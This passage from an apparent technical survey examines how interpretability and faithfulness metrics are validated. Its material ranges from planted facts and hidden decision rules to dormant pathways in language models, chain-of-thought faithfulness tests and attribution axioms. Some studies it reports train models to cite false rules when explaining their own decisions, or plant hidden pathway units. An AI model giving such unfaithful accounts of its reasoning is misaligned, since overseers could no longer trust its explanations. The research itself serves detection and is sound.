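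The proof applies to the altered model, and Somani does not claim that the original closed quotes in this way. Before the replacement, the model still chose the right quote mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when both heads were set to zero, which is evidence that it had another way to close quotes. The verified circuit can therefore be correct without being the only one, much like the alternative circuits in GPT-2. The solver also found an input outside the declared domain on which a claim fails.

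Solvers can supply explanations known to be false as well as true ones. In a separate experiment, Somani proposed a short program as an explanation of a quote-closing circuit from earlier research, and checked the program using a small network that imitated the circuit. The program agreed with every example used to select it, so a metric that measured agreement on those examples would have given it a perfect score. But the solver found a counterexample, a double quote mark between two exclamation marks, for which the circuit produced a single quote and the program produced a double one.

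## Facts and behaviours planted in trained language models

Researchers can also change one thing in an ordinary language model. Most of the model's mechanism stays unknown, but the change is a known part of the right explanation for any answer that depends on it. The ground truth covers much less than in a compiled model, but the rest of the network was trained for general use.

### Same answer, different reasons

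To estimate diagnosticity, Chan and colleagues used random importance scores as the less faithful explanation in each pair. That does not work for explanations in words, because random text is not an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead edit two copies of a model so that they should give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they change the capital of France to Berlin in the first copy and to London in the second. Both should answer "No" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" should then be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

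They call the resulting score causal diagnosticity. For a metric F, an edited copy M₁, its own explanation e₁ and the other copy's explanation e₂, it is

D(F) = share of pairs in which F(e₁, M₁) > F(e₂, M₁)

There are four tasks:

- **Fact-checking:** the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. One copy has her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer.
- **Analogy:** the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". Paris is the capital of France in one copy and merely a French city in the other.
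- **Object counting:** the question is how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two in both copies, but in one of them the countertop is a fruit and the grape is furniture.
- **Multi-step reasoning:** the question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. Genghis Khan has seven children in one copy and eleven in the other.

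Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using explanations written to match the edits. Four of the metrics alter a chain of thought and measure how much the answer's probability changes. Early Answering cuts off part of the chain, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes swaps a word for its opposite. For these three, a larger change counts as greater faithfulness. The fourth, Paraphrasing, rewords the chain, so a smaller change is better. A fifth metric, CC-SHAP, checks whether the same input words matter to the answer and to the explanation. The table lists the Qwen score first, then the Gemma score.

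| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
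| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

A metric that ranked each pair at random would score about 0.50, and no metric did significantly better than that on every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, with all eight of its scores above 0.50, but only five significantly above, and the highest was 0.609. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning, although that task had only 200 questions, too few to detect a small advantage.

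Filler Tokens scored 0.824 on one model and 0.280 on the other for the same fact-checking task, perhaps partly because it ignores whether an explanation raises or lowers the answer's probability. Suppose the answer "No" has a probability of 0.80 when the chain is only dots. A faithful explanation raises it to 0.90, while an unfaithful one contradicts the edit and lowers it to 0.60. The unfaithful explanation then gets the better score, 0.20 against 0.10. Sun and colleagues later adopted these continuous scores but kept the sign, so an explanation that lowers the answer's probability gets a negative score.

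### Ties and yes/no metrics

The other two metrics apply to explanations written after the answer. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer, and it never scored above 0.077. Counterfactual Edits inserts a random word into the question and marks the explanation unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation does not mention the word. It scored 0.000 on every task and model.

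These figures look so bad mostly because of ties, which count as failures here too. A metric with only two possible outputs ties whenever it gives both explanations the same one. If it labelled each explanation faithful at random with probability p, it would rank the pair correctly with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. The baseline of 0.50 is therefore fair only for metrics with continuous scores.

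The four metrics that alter the chain of thought also gave yes/no verdicts originally, based on whether the answer changed. On Qwen's fact-checking pairs, the yes/no version of Filler Tokens scored 0.008, compared with 0.824 for the continuous version. Paraphrasing scored 0.278 and 0.561 respectively. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic. They are certainly more useful for choosing between two explanations, because a yes/no metric can give both the same verdict.

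### Verifying the edit

An edit can serve as ground truth only if someone has shown that it worked, so this validation method itself needs validation. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. If an edit has worked, the explanation that matches it should have a lower perplexity than the other explanation in the pair. This held for almost all of the fact-checking pairs, but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs. They suggest that the analogy edits contradicted facts too widely known for the edits to override.

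If perplexity is a good guide, more than half of the analogy pairs are in the wrong order. Chan and colleagues' margin of error, ε, is then above one half, so the estimate could be almost anything. A perfect metric might score below 0.50 on this task. CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 on Gemma, the highest in the table, comes from the same task, so it is very hard to interpret.

However, perplexity may not be a good guide, because it measures how likely a sentence is, not whether the fact in the sentence produced the answer. The two analogy explanations are also worded differently, and one wording could be less likely for reasons unrelated to the edit. In the main experiments, the "edit" was only a sentence in the prompt, with an instruction to use it in answering, and the model's weights stayed the same. Once the prompt says that Rihanna is a lawyer, an explanation that repeats this should have low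 perplexity, even if the fact played no part in the model's answer.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, an editing method that does change the weights. They found that scores under the two editing methods correlated strongly (0.91 on fact-checking) and concluded that the choice of method makes little difference. But the strong correlation is due to Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits, which score near zero under both methods. Without them, the correlation on fact-checking is about −0.4. With MEMIT, Filler Tokens fell from 0.824 to 0.459 and Early Answering from 0.752 to 0.484, so their success on Qwen seems to depend on having the new fact in the prompt.

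Requiring both copies to give the same answer also removes the easiest way to check whether an edit worked in three of the four tasks. In fact-checking, a successful edit changes the original answer from "Yes" to "No", so a failure would be visible. In the other three tasks, the answer is the same whether or not the edit worked. For example, a model that still counts the grape and the kiwifruit will answer "two", as it would if it had accepted the countertop as a fruit.

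Researchers who plant a fact know that they made the change, but an explanation that cites the fact is faithful only if the model uses it to reach its answer and uses nothing else that the explanation ought to mention. Suppose the question is whether a woman is a singer, and the planted sentence says that she is a lawyer. Being a lawyer does not prevent her from being a singer, but the model may answer "No" because it treats the new sentence as a correction to the question. In that case, the explanation "she is a lawyer, not a singer" repeats the planted fact but misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

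### Two models in a presumed order

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, test metrics without changing a model. They compare two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, on hard multiple-choice questions with a hint added to the prompt. They keep only the questions on which the hint changed the model's answer, so the hint is known to be a cause, as a planted fact is meant to be. Four language models then judged whether the hint's influence was acknowledged in each chain of thought. It was acknowledged in 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains and 54.3% of DeepSeek's. Jia and colleagues treat this as the true order of the two models and check which metrics reproduce it.

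One of the metrics, KL-Nec, measures whether the model needs its chain of thought. It hides the chain from the part of the calculation that produces the answer, and measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers move. With P for the prompt, C for the chain, A for the answer and KL for a standard measure of the distance between two distributions:

KL-Nec = KL( p(A given P and C), p(A given P) )

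A larger shift should mean a more faithful chain. KL-Nec separated the two models clearly but ranked them in the wrong order, with the smaller shift for Qwen3-8B. Gradient-based metrics, which compare how sensitive the answer is to the prompt and to the chain, gave the expected order, as did a metric based on how well another model can infer the answer from the chain alone.

Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec does not reliably show which model is more faithful. But they define necessity (the answer depends on the chain) and completeness (the chain contains everything in the prompt that matters to the answer) as logically independent, and admitting the hint is a matter of completeness. A model could write that it is following the hint and still give the same answer with the chain hidden, because the hint is in the prompt. KL-Nec would then correctly indicate that the chain was unnecessary.

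The test also gives little support to the metrics that passed. Statistical tests show that these metrics differ between the two models, but the models also differ in size and training. With only two models, any metric that separates them has an even chance of ranking them as the judges did. A convincing test would need many models whose order is known, or one model trained to different degrees of openness.

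Jia and colleagues found a second fault without relying on the presumed order. Another of their metrics, KL-DE, measures how much the answer depends directly on the prompt by hiding the prompt instead of the chain. In a model trained to repair computer code, KL-DE scores varied strongly and irregularly with the model's confidence, while the corresponding gradient metric varied much more smoothly.

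### Hidden rules with known fields

Training can plant a whole decision rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to answer yes or no according to its own hidden rule. In one scenario, the input describes a situation in ten fields, such as the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their answers with the true rule, a third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields, and the rest learned no explanations.

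The explanations matter because of what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If prompting a model is enough to get its rule, a tool that reads the model's activations can appear to work without having found anything new. They prove that the tool's output can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the output carries about the model's decision beyond the examples and explanation already available. If the explanation contains the whole rule, I is zero.

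In the experiment, a language model saw ten of the fine-tuned model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second language model used that rule to predict the fine-tuned model's decisions on 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage predicted correctly, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 percentage points.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
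|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

RelP, which is related to the gradient method, was the best tool for models that gave dishonest explanations of their own behaviour. Neither the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into the words they make most likely, nor features from SAEs were better than no tool.

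Because the true rule is known, Zhong and colleagues could also directly compare the fields named in each inferred rule with those in the true one. For models without explanations, RelP raised the F1 score for identifying the fields from 61.6 to 78.4, while accuracy rose by 4.7 points. For rules that use four fields, F1 rose by 22.7 points and accuracy by 3.6. Predictive accuracy can therefore badly understate what a tool has found, because someone who knows the right fields still needs the right thresholds to predict the decisions.

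A further analysis used the tools' raw scores for each field, without a language model in between. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained more than half of the variation in RelP's scores. The logit lens responded mostly to the fields' names. Rule membership explained about 2% of the variation in its scores, and the identity of the field explained 47%.

The edits here are better verified than those in causal diagnosticity. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation inputs, which matters because the benchmark's answers depend on whether the planting worked. If the fields vary independently, a model can hardly reach that accuracy without using most of the fields in its rule, though it could still ignore one that rarely changes the outcome. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models contain decision trees, so the benchmark can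 identify which fields matter but cannot be used to check an explanation of how the model combines them. The poor result for SAEs also supports a narrower conclusion, because the SAEs came from a published collection for the Gemma 2 models and may lack features for a rule added later by fine-tuning.

### Pathways that ordinary inputs never use

Interchange interventions, like those Méloux and colleagues used on their XOR networks, can put a network in an unnatural state where a pathway it doesn't normally use produces the predicted answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, to test whether they could be detected.

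Each pathway unit responds to activity in one direction, with a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt produces. If that highest value is 3.0 and the threshold is 3.2, the unit outputs zero on every test prompt and doesn't affect the model's answers. If an intervention raises the activity to 4.2, the unit outputs 1.0 and pushes the model towards one of the answers. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

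This design has the most secure ground truth of any in this section because researchers can switch off the planted units. If an intervention succeeds with the units on but the answer flips back with them off, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism. An intervention that works with the units off may still be using the wrong mechanism, such as another dormant pathway that the model already had.

Earlier researchers tried to detect unnatural interventions by measuring how far the altered activations lie from natural ones. On the pronoun task, two common distances of this kind had an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. Those interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones were, possibly because a planted pathway can change the decision with a smaller shift in activations than the model's own mechanism often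 needs.

Liu and Chen propose a different metric, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). It repeats the intervention while holding every later neuron within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears:

HPC = (lead before − lead after) / typical lead on natural inputs

If the lead falls from 4 to 1 and a typical lead is 3, HPC is 1. Negative results count as zero. HPC had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that push individual neurons out of their natural range. The test's design partly explains this result, because holding neurons within their range nearly switches those pathways off. Liu and Chen therefore treat these cases as a sanity check. The harder test used pathways spread over 128 neurons, where each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unnatural. The AUC on this test was between 0.39 and 0.70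 for the three larger models. A variant that also corrects unnatural combinations did better on most tasks, but was still at chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction in the activations so that swapping it changes the answer. Researchers take a high success rate (interchange intervention accuracy) as evidence that the model stores the relevant variable there. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted pathways of the easier kinds, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. A high success rate would then be almost no evidence about the natural mechanism. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

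Planted pathways can show what a test for such pathways would miss, though not how often they occur in ordinary models. In the four unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had an HPC above 1. The same threshold caught 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes through the easier pathways, so the low figure is good evidence that these models rarely rely on pathways of that kind on these tasks. It caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes through the combined pathways, so the low figure is almost no evidence about how often the models rely on that kind.

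Liu and Chen did find one suspicious pattern in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. They ran a version of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found or the main direction of variation in the activations. On the task with "is" and "are", 49 of this version's 154 successes had an HPC above 1. They describe these only as candidates, because an unmodified model has no planted units to switch off.

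## The transfer assumption

Most of the tests described so far used models or data that researchers built or altered for the purpose. Developers want to use metrics on ordinary models, so they need a reason to think that a metric that works in these tests also works on ordinary models.

Let V(F, M) be the validity of metric F on model M, measured for instance by diagnosticity, and let p(M) be a list of properties of M. A result on a constructed model C carries over to a real model R if two conditions hold:

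1. V(F, M) depends on nothing about M except the properties in p(M).
2. C and R share those properties: p(C) = p(R).

Therefore V(F, C) = V(F, R). In practice, a rough match is enough as long as the remaining differences have little effect on V.

Researchers can check the second condition for a model's size or the spread of its weights. They cannot easily check it for the number of features a model represents, because counting features requires an interpretability method they already trust, which brings back the regress. The first condition is even harder to check, because a direct check would require measuring V on real models with different properties, and nobody can do that. But researchers can vary one property of a constructed model at a time and add that property to the list if V changes.

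### Properties that constructed models may lack

In a language model with superposition, changing one feature disturbs others. The semi-synthetic transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained have too few features for this to happen, so a metric that deletes a direction from the activations may give cleaner results on them than on a language model.

The semi-synthetic models also lack redundancy. GPT-2 small has backup heads and at least two largely separate circuits for the sentences about Mary and John. The interchange loss used to train the semi-synthetic models discourages such redundancy because it penalizes any backup that restores the old answer after a swap. A metric that removes one component at a time and treats components with small effects as unimportant should therefore do better on these models than on GPT-2.

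The semi-synthetic models also keep each step of the program in a whole attention head or MLP, whereas an ordinary model may spread one step over many neurons. Liu and Chen's test for hidden pathways became much less accurate when they spread a pathway over 128 neurons.

Finally, an ordinary model may use several mechanisms for what people regard as one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that a common score for circuits can hide this. With m for the right answer's lead over an alternative, the score is

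f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(whole model) − m(empty circuit))

A circuit that matches the whole model scores 1, and one that does no better than an empty circuit scores 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, Rai and colleagues found one circuit for addition and another for recalling which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The model therefore seems to handle the two tasks differently. But when they searched on an equal mixture of both tasks, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Those scores don't show that the circuit merges two mechanisms.

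The same could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions of the same task, such as questions about the first and the eighth object in a list. Each version's circuit also worked on the other version in only 43 pairs. This doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, because each circuit kept only 5% of the model's connections, and a different 5% might have worked for both versions. But testing the score on a model that runs a single program could never reveal this weakness.

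### A worked example

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a metric is valid on real models, and that 90% of valid metrics would pass a certain test on a constructed model. The value of a pass then depends on q, the probability that an invalid metric would pass as well. By Bayes' rule,

P(valid, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q)

If q is 0.2, this is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. But if the constructed model has no backup components, and backup components are what mislead most of the invalid metrics, those metrics will pass almost as often as valid ones. If q is 0.8, a pass raises the probability only to 0.45/0.85, or 0.53.

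| Probability that the metric is valid | q = 0.2 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After a pass | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| After a failure | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Repeating the test on similar models would add little because the passes would not be independent. A metric that only backup components can mislead will pass on every model that lacks those components. If the passes were independent, five of them would raise the probability to 0.64 with q at 0.8.

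### Why failures usually carry over better

In both columns, a failure moves the probability further than a pass does, because the example assumes that valid metrics rarely fail. This is reasonable if the constructed model is an easier case than a real one. Gupta and colleagues make this argument for their own benchmark, saying that a method that cannot find the right circuit in a tiny model with one task will also fail in a leading language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise describe their artificial activations as a lower-bound test for SAEs. Every feature in the data is a direction in activation space, which is what SAEs are designed to find.

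The argument breaks down when a constructed model is easier in most respects but harder in one. The very small gradients of the semi-synthetic models could make a gradient-based method fail there and still work well on ordinary models. The perfect SAE's low rank under spurious correlation removal (SCR) may be another case, because an attribute such as gender might involve many features in a language model instead of one or two. If such oddities made half of all valid metrics fail, a failure would lower the probability that a metric is valid only to 0.38, instead of 0.11, even with q at 0.2. A failure is most informative when researchers can trace it to a property that ordinary models share.

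### The same metrics on four versions of the artificial data

Chanin tested whether the results for SAE metrics depended on the details of the artificial activations. One new version made the features' strengths more variable, another halved the features' frequency, and a third raised it by half. The table gives the rank correlations of SCR and sparse probing, at their usual settings, with MCC, which measures how well the SAEs recovered the true directions. "All SAEs" includes the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones.

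| Version of the data | SCR, trained SAEs | SCR, all SAEs | Sparse probing, trained SAEs | Sparse probing, all SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.65 | +0.64 | +0.49 | +0.58 |
| More variable strengths | +0.90 | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.98 |
| Features half as frequent | +0.30 | +0.55 | 0.00 | +0.68 |
| Features 1.5 times as frequent | −0.10 | +0.13 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

Chanin emphasises the fall in SCR's correlation from +0.90 to −0.10 and argues that chance in the choice of tasks cannot explain it. But each new version had only five trained SAEs, and a correlation across five items is very imprecise. The correlation for sparse probing, the metric Chanin recommends, varies just as much, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relationship between MCC and sparsity in that version. This may be right, but SCR's low value might have a similar explanation. With the perfect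 and damaged SAEs included, SCR's correlation varies less and is never negative, though it is still weak in the last version.

The result of sparse probing's negative control also depends on the data. On features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, sparse probing's correlation with MCC across all SAEs should be near zero. It was +0.23 in the original data and +0.13 with features half as frequent, but +0.73 with more frequent features and +0.67 with more variable strengths. Chanin suggests that when the rare features are active often enough, a probe can detect them through related features that the SAE did learn. Validity therefore also depends on feature frequency, which is unknown for language models.

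Failures did not always persist either. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) had a correlation of only +0.18 across all SAEs on common features in the original data, but between +0.65 and +0.77 in the three new versions. The stronger argument against TPP and SCR is still that their scores fell during training on Gemma-2-2B, since this result doesn't depend on transfer from artificial data. Chanin also warns that even the metrics that passed may not be correct on language models.

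### How realistic the constructed models are

Gupta and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their models resemble ordinary ones. They first compared three small transformers that track the fraction of "x"s in a text: one compiled, one semi-synthetic and one trained in the usual way. In one weight matrix, the values in the semi-synthetic model had nearly the same distribution as those in the ordinarily trained model, unlike those in the compiled model. This is weak evidence that the mechanisms are alike, because shuffling the entries of a matrix would break the computation without changing their distribution.

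Their other comparison used 11 tasks. They ran ACDC, a circuit discovery method, on all three kinds of model, replaced the outputs of the components it rejected with averages, and recorded accuracy at different thresholds. The results for the semi-synthetic models correlated more closely with those for the ordinarily trained models than the results for the compiled models did. This comparison is more relevant to circuit discovery, but ACDC is one of the methods the benchmark is supposed to test. In both comparisons, the ordinarily trained models were also small networks that had learned a single task, not language models.

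Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched some properties of their artificial activations to real ones. The average length of an activation vector is the same as in one layer of Pythia-160M, for example. They had to guess others, including how strongly the features correlate, and they warn of "unknown unknowns". Their main evidence of realism is that SAEs show five of the same patterns on the artificial data as on language models:

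- Matryoshka SAEs score well on SAEBench although they reconstruct activations poorly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations well but score poorly on SAEBench.
- SAE features detect concepts less accurately than ordinary classifiers do.
- Using more features at a time raises recall and lowers precision.
- Two popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, perform about equally well.

Researchers observed the first two patterns on language models partly through scores from SAEBench, which includes SCR, TPP and sparse probing. The third and fourth patterns come from probing with SAE features. The reasoning is therefore partly circular, because these scores help establish that the artificial data are realistic, and Chanin then uses the data to judge the scores. If the scores are misleading on language models, the case that the artificial data are realistic is weaker.

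The argument is not entirely circular, because anyone can measure reconstruction without knowing the true features and can check concept detection against labels on the text. Both sources of evidence would remain valid even if SCR and TPP were worthless. But five broad patterns are limited evidence, and quite different artificial data might reproduce them too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the main pattern, with Matryoshka best at recovering features and Matching Pursuit best at reconstruction, was mostly stable when they varied the data, though the standard SAE design had the best MCC when strengths were more variable.

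### Rankings on known and unknown circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison because it covers both kinds of model. It scores circuit discovery methods on a semi-synthetic transformer with a known circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, and on ordinary language models completing similar sentences. For the known circuit, the score is the AUC over connections. For the ordinary models, the benchmark takes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and calculates f for each. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1, so lower is better.

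| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with swaps | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
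| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching replaces the signal in each connection and measures the effect, which attribution patching estimates. The replacement is either an average signal or the signal from an altered sentence. The information flow routes method finds similar activations without any intervention.

Integrated gradients over activations did well in every column. For the other methods, scores on the known circuit were a mediocre predictor of scores on the ordinary models. Across nine methods, excluding exact patching, the published scores on the known circuit have a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those on GPT-2 and 0.6 with those on Qwen. The correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen is about 0.9.

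The columns use different scores as well as different models, so the gap could come from either. Attribution patching did slightly better with averages than with swaps on the known circuit, but far better with swaps on GPT-2. CMD removes connections by swapping, and Mueller and colleagues expected it to favour methods that do the same. Ju and colleagues found this bias when they varied the edit inside a deletion metric. A cleaner experiment would be to calculate CMD on the model with the known circuit and check whether it ranks the methods in the same order as AUC, which would test the metric as well as the methods.

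Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. They also note that measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. This second problem cannot fully explain the result, because ACDC also tests connections one at a time and did best on the models in Gupta and colleagues' evaluation.

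A later competition used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports some very low CMDs for newly submitted methods but gives no scores for them on the known circuit, so it is unclear whether they are better at finding the true circuit or only at lowering CMD. One of them, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen, so even a result on one ordinary model may not carry over to another.

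### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planting a fact or habit in a trained language model avoids many of these differences, because superposition and backup components remain in place. But fine-tuning can introduce a new difference. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared language models before and after training on narrow material, such as documents asserting false facts. The activations differed consistently, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding this difference to a model's activations as it wrote made the output resemble the fine-tuning data. An agent with access to these results identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly better than agents that could only prompt the model.

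Planted cases may therefore be too easy. A metric could score an explanation higher for mentioning the planted fact because traces of that fact are present on every input, whether or not the model used it for the answer. Comparing two edited copies of a model would not remove the problem, since each copy could contain traces of its own edit. In the worked example, such traces would raise q, the probability that an invalid metric passes.

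Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, and found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them. Researchers could test a metric on models fine-tuned with and without the pretraining text. If the metric worked only on the models fine-tuned without that text, it was probably detecting the traces.

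## Axioms and definitions of faithfulness

A proof that a metric is valid for every model would remove the need to argue from constructed models to real ones. Those who reject premise 2 of the regress argument attempt such a proof with axioms, which are properties that any faithful explanation must have. They accept any explanation that satisfies the axioms, so the axioms must also exclude unfaithful explanations.

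### Axioms for attributions

The best-known axioms concern how to divide a model's output among its input features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, list five that hold for Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs.
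- **Sensitivity:** a feature that the model does not depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two models with the same output on every input get the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** two features get equal attributions if the model treats them alike and their values are equal, both in the input and in the baseline.

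The three Shapley axioms described earlier are versions of symmetry, sensitivity and linearity for games. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, because the players' shares add up to the whole payoff. Implementation invariance suits explanations of a model's outputs but would be the wrong requirement for circuits, since two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms.

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way:

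attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

Suppose f = x₁ × x₂², the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. At a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the partial derivative is α² for x₁ and 2α² for x₂. These average 1/3 and 2/3 over the line, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a third of the credit and x₂ two thirds. The Shapley value is instead computed by switching the features from 0 to 1 one at a time. The first switch changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2.

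Both divisions satisfy all five axioms, so the axioms allow at least two answers even when everyone agrees on the baseline. A theorem singles out Integrated Gradients only among methods that follow one path from the baseline to the input, and the Shapley value averages over several.

### Two attributions for the same model

Researchers often replace the single baseline with an average over the data, so they must decide how to fill in the features treated as unknown. Janzing and colleagues show how much this choice matters with a small example. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 1).

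We can draw the unknown features either independently of the known ones or conditionally, so that they fit the known ones. The table gives the model's average output under each option.

| Known features | Independent draw | Conditional draw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. If x₂ is known to be 1, an independent draw still sets x₁ to 1 only half the time, while a conditional draw always does.

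With independent draws, adding x₁ raises the average output by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and adding x₂ never changes it, so the Shapley values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With conditional draws, whichever feature comes first raises the average by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each feature has a Shapley value of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

Both answers add up to 0.5, the gap between the output of 1 and the average output. Each also satisfies the other Shapley axioms for its own column. The conditional answer gives x₂ credit even though the model ignores it. This does not violate the axiom that an irrelevant feature gets nothing, because the axiom applies to the game in the table, where x₂ does contribute. The axioms do not determine which column describes the model, so they cannot determine which attribution is faithful.

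Janzing and colleagues argue that independent draws are correct and conditional draws are wrong. They think the question is what happens to the output when someone sets an input of the program, and setting x₂ by hand leaves x₁ unchanged. The original SHAP proposal used conditional draws and treated independent ones as a convenient approximation.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports an objection to independent draws, that they can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. In the example, they require running the model on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. The paper itself proposes counting a feature's total effect, including its effect through other features in the world. The attributions are then 0.25 each if x₂ causes x₁ in the world, or 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ if x₁ causes x₂.

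*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses a definition from logic instead. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that is sufficient for the prediction. Knowing x₁ is sufficient here, so x₂ seems irrelevant. But if we count only inputs that occur in the data, knowing x₂ is also sufficient, and the same disagreement arises.

The answer 0.5 and 0 is more faithful to what the model computes, because the program never reads x₂. That judgement comes from reading a one-line program, not from any axiom.

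Researchers can even disagree about whether an axiom has failed. Suppose a model adds two independent numbers, each either 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%. For the input (2, 2), the attributions are 0.1 and 0.5, although the model treats the numbers alike. Some researchers called this a violation of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable because the more unusual value moves the sum further from its average.

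### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that satisfying the axioms can make an attribution useless for predicting how the output will respond to a small change in one feature, which is a common use of attributions. They assume completeness and a weak form of linearity, which requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

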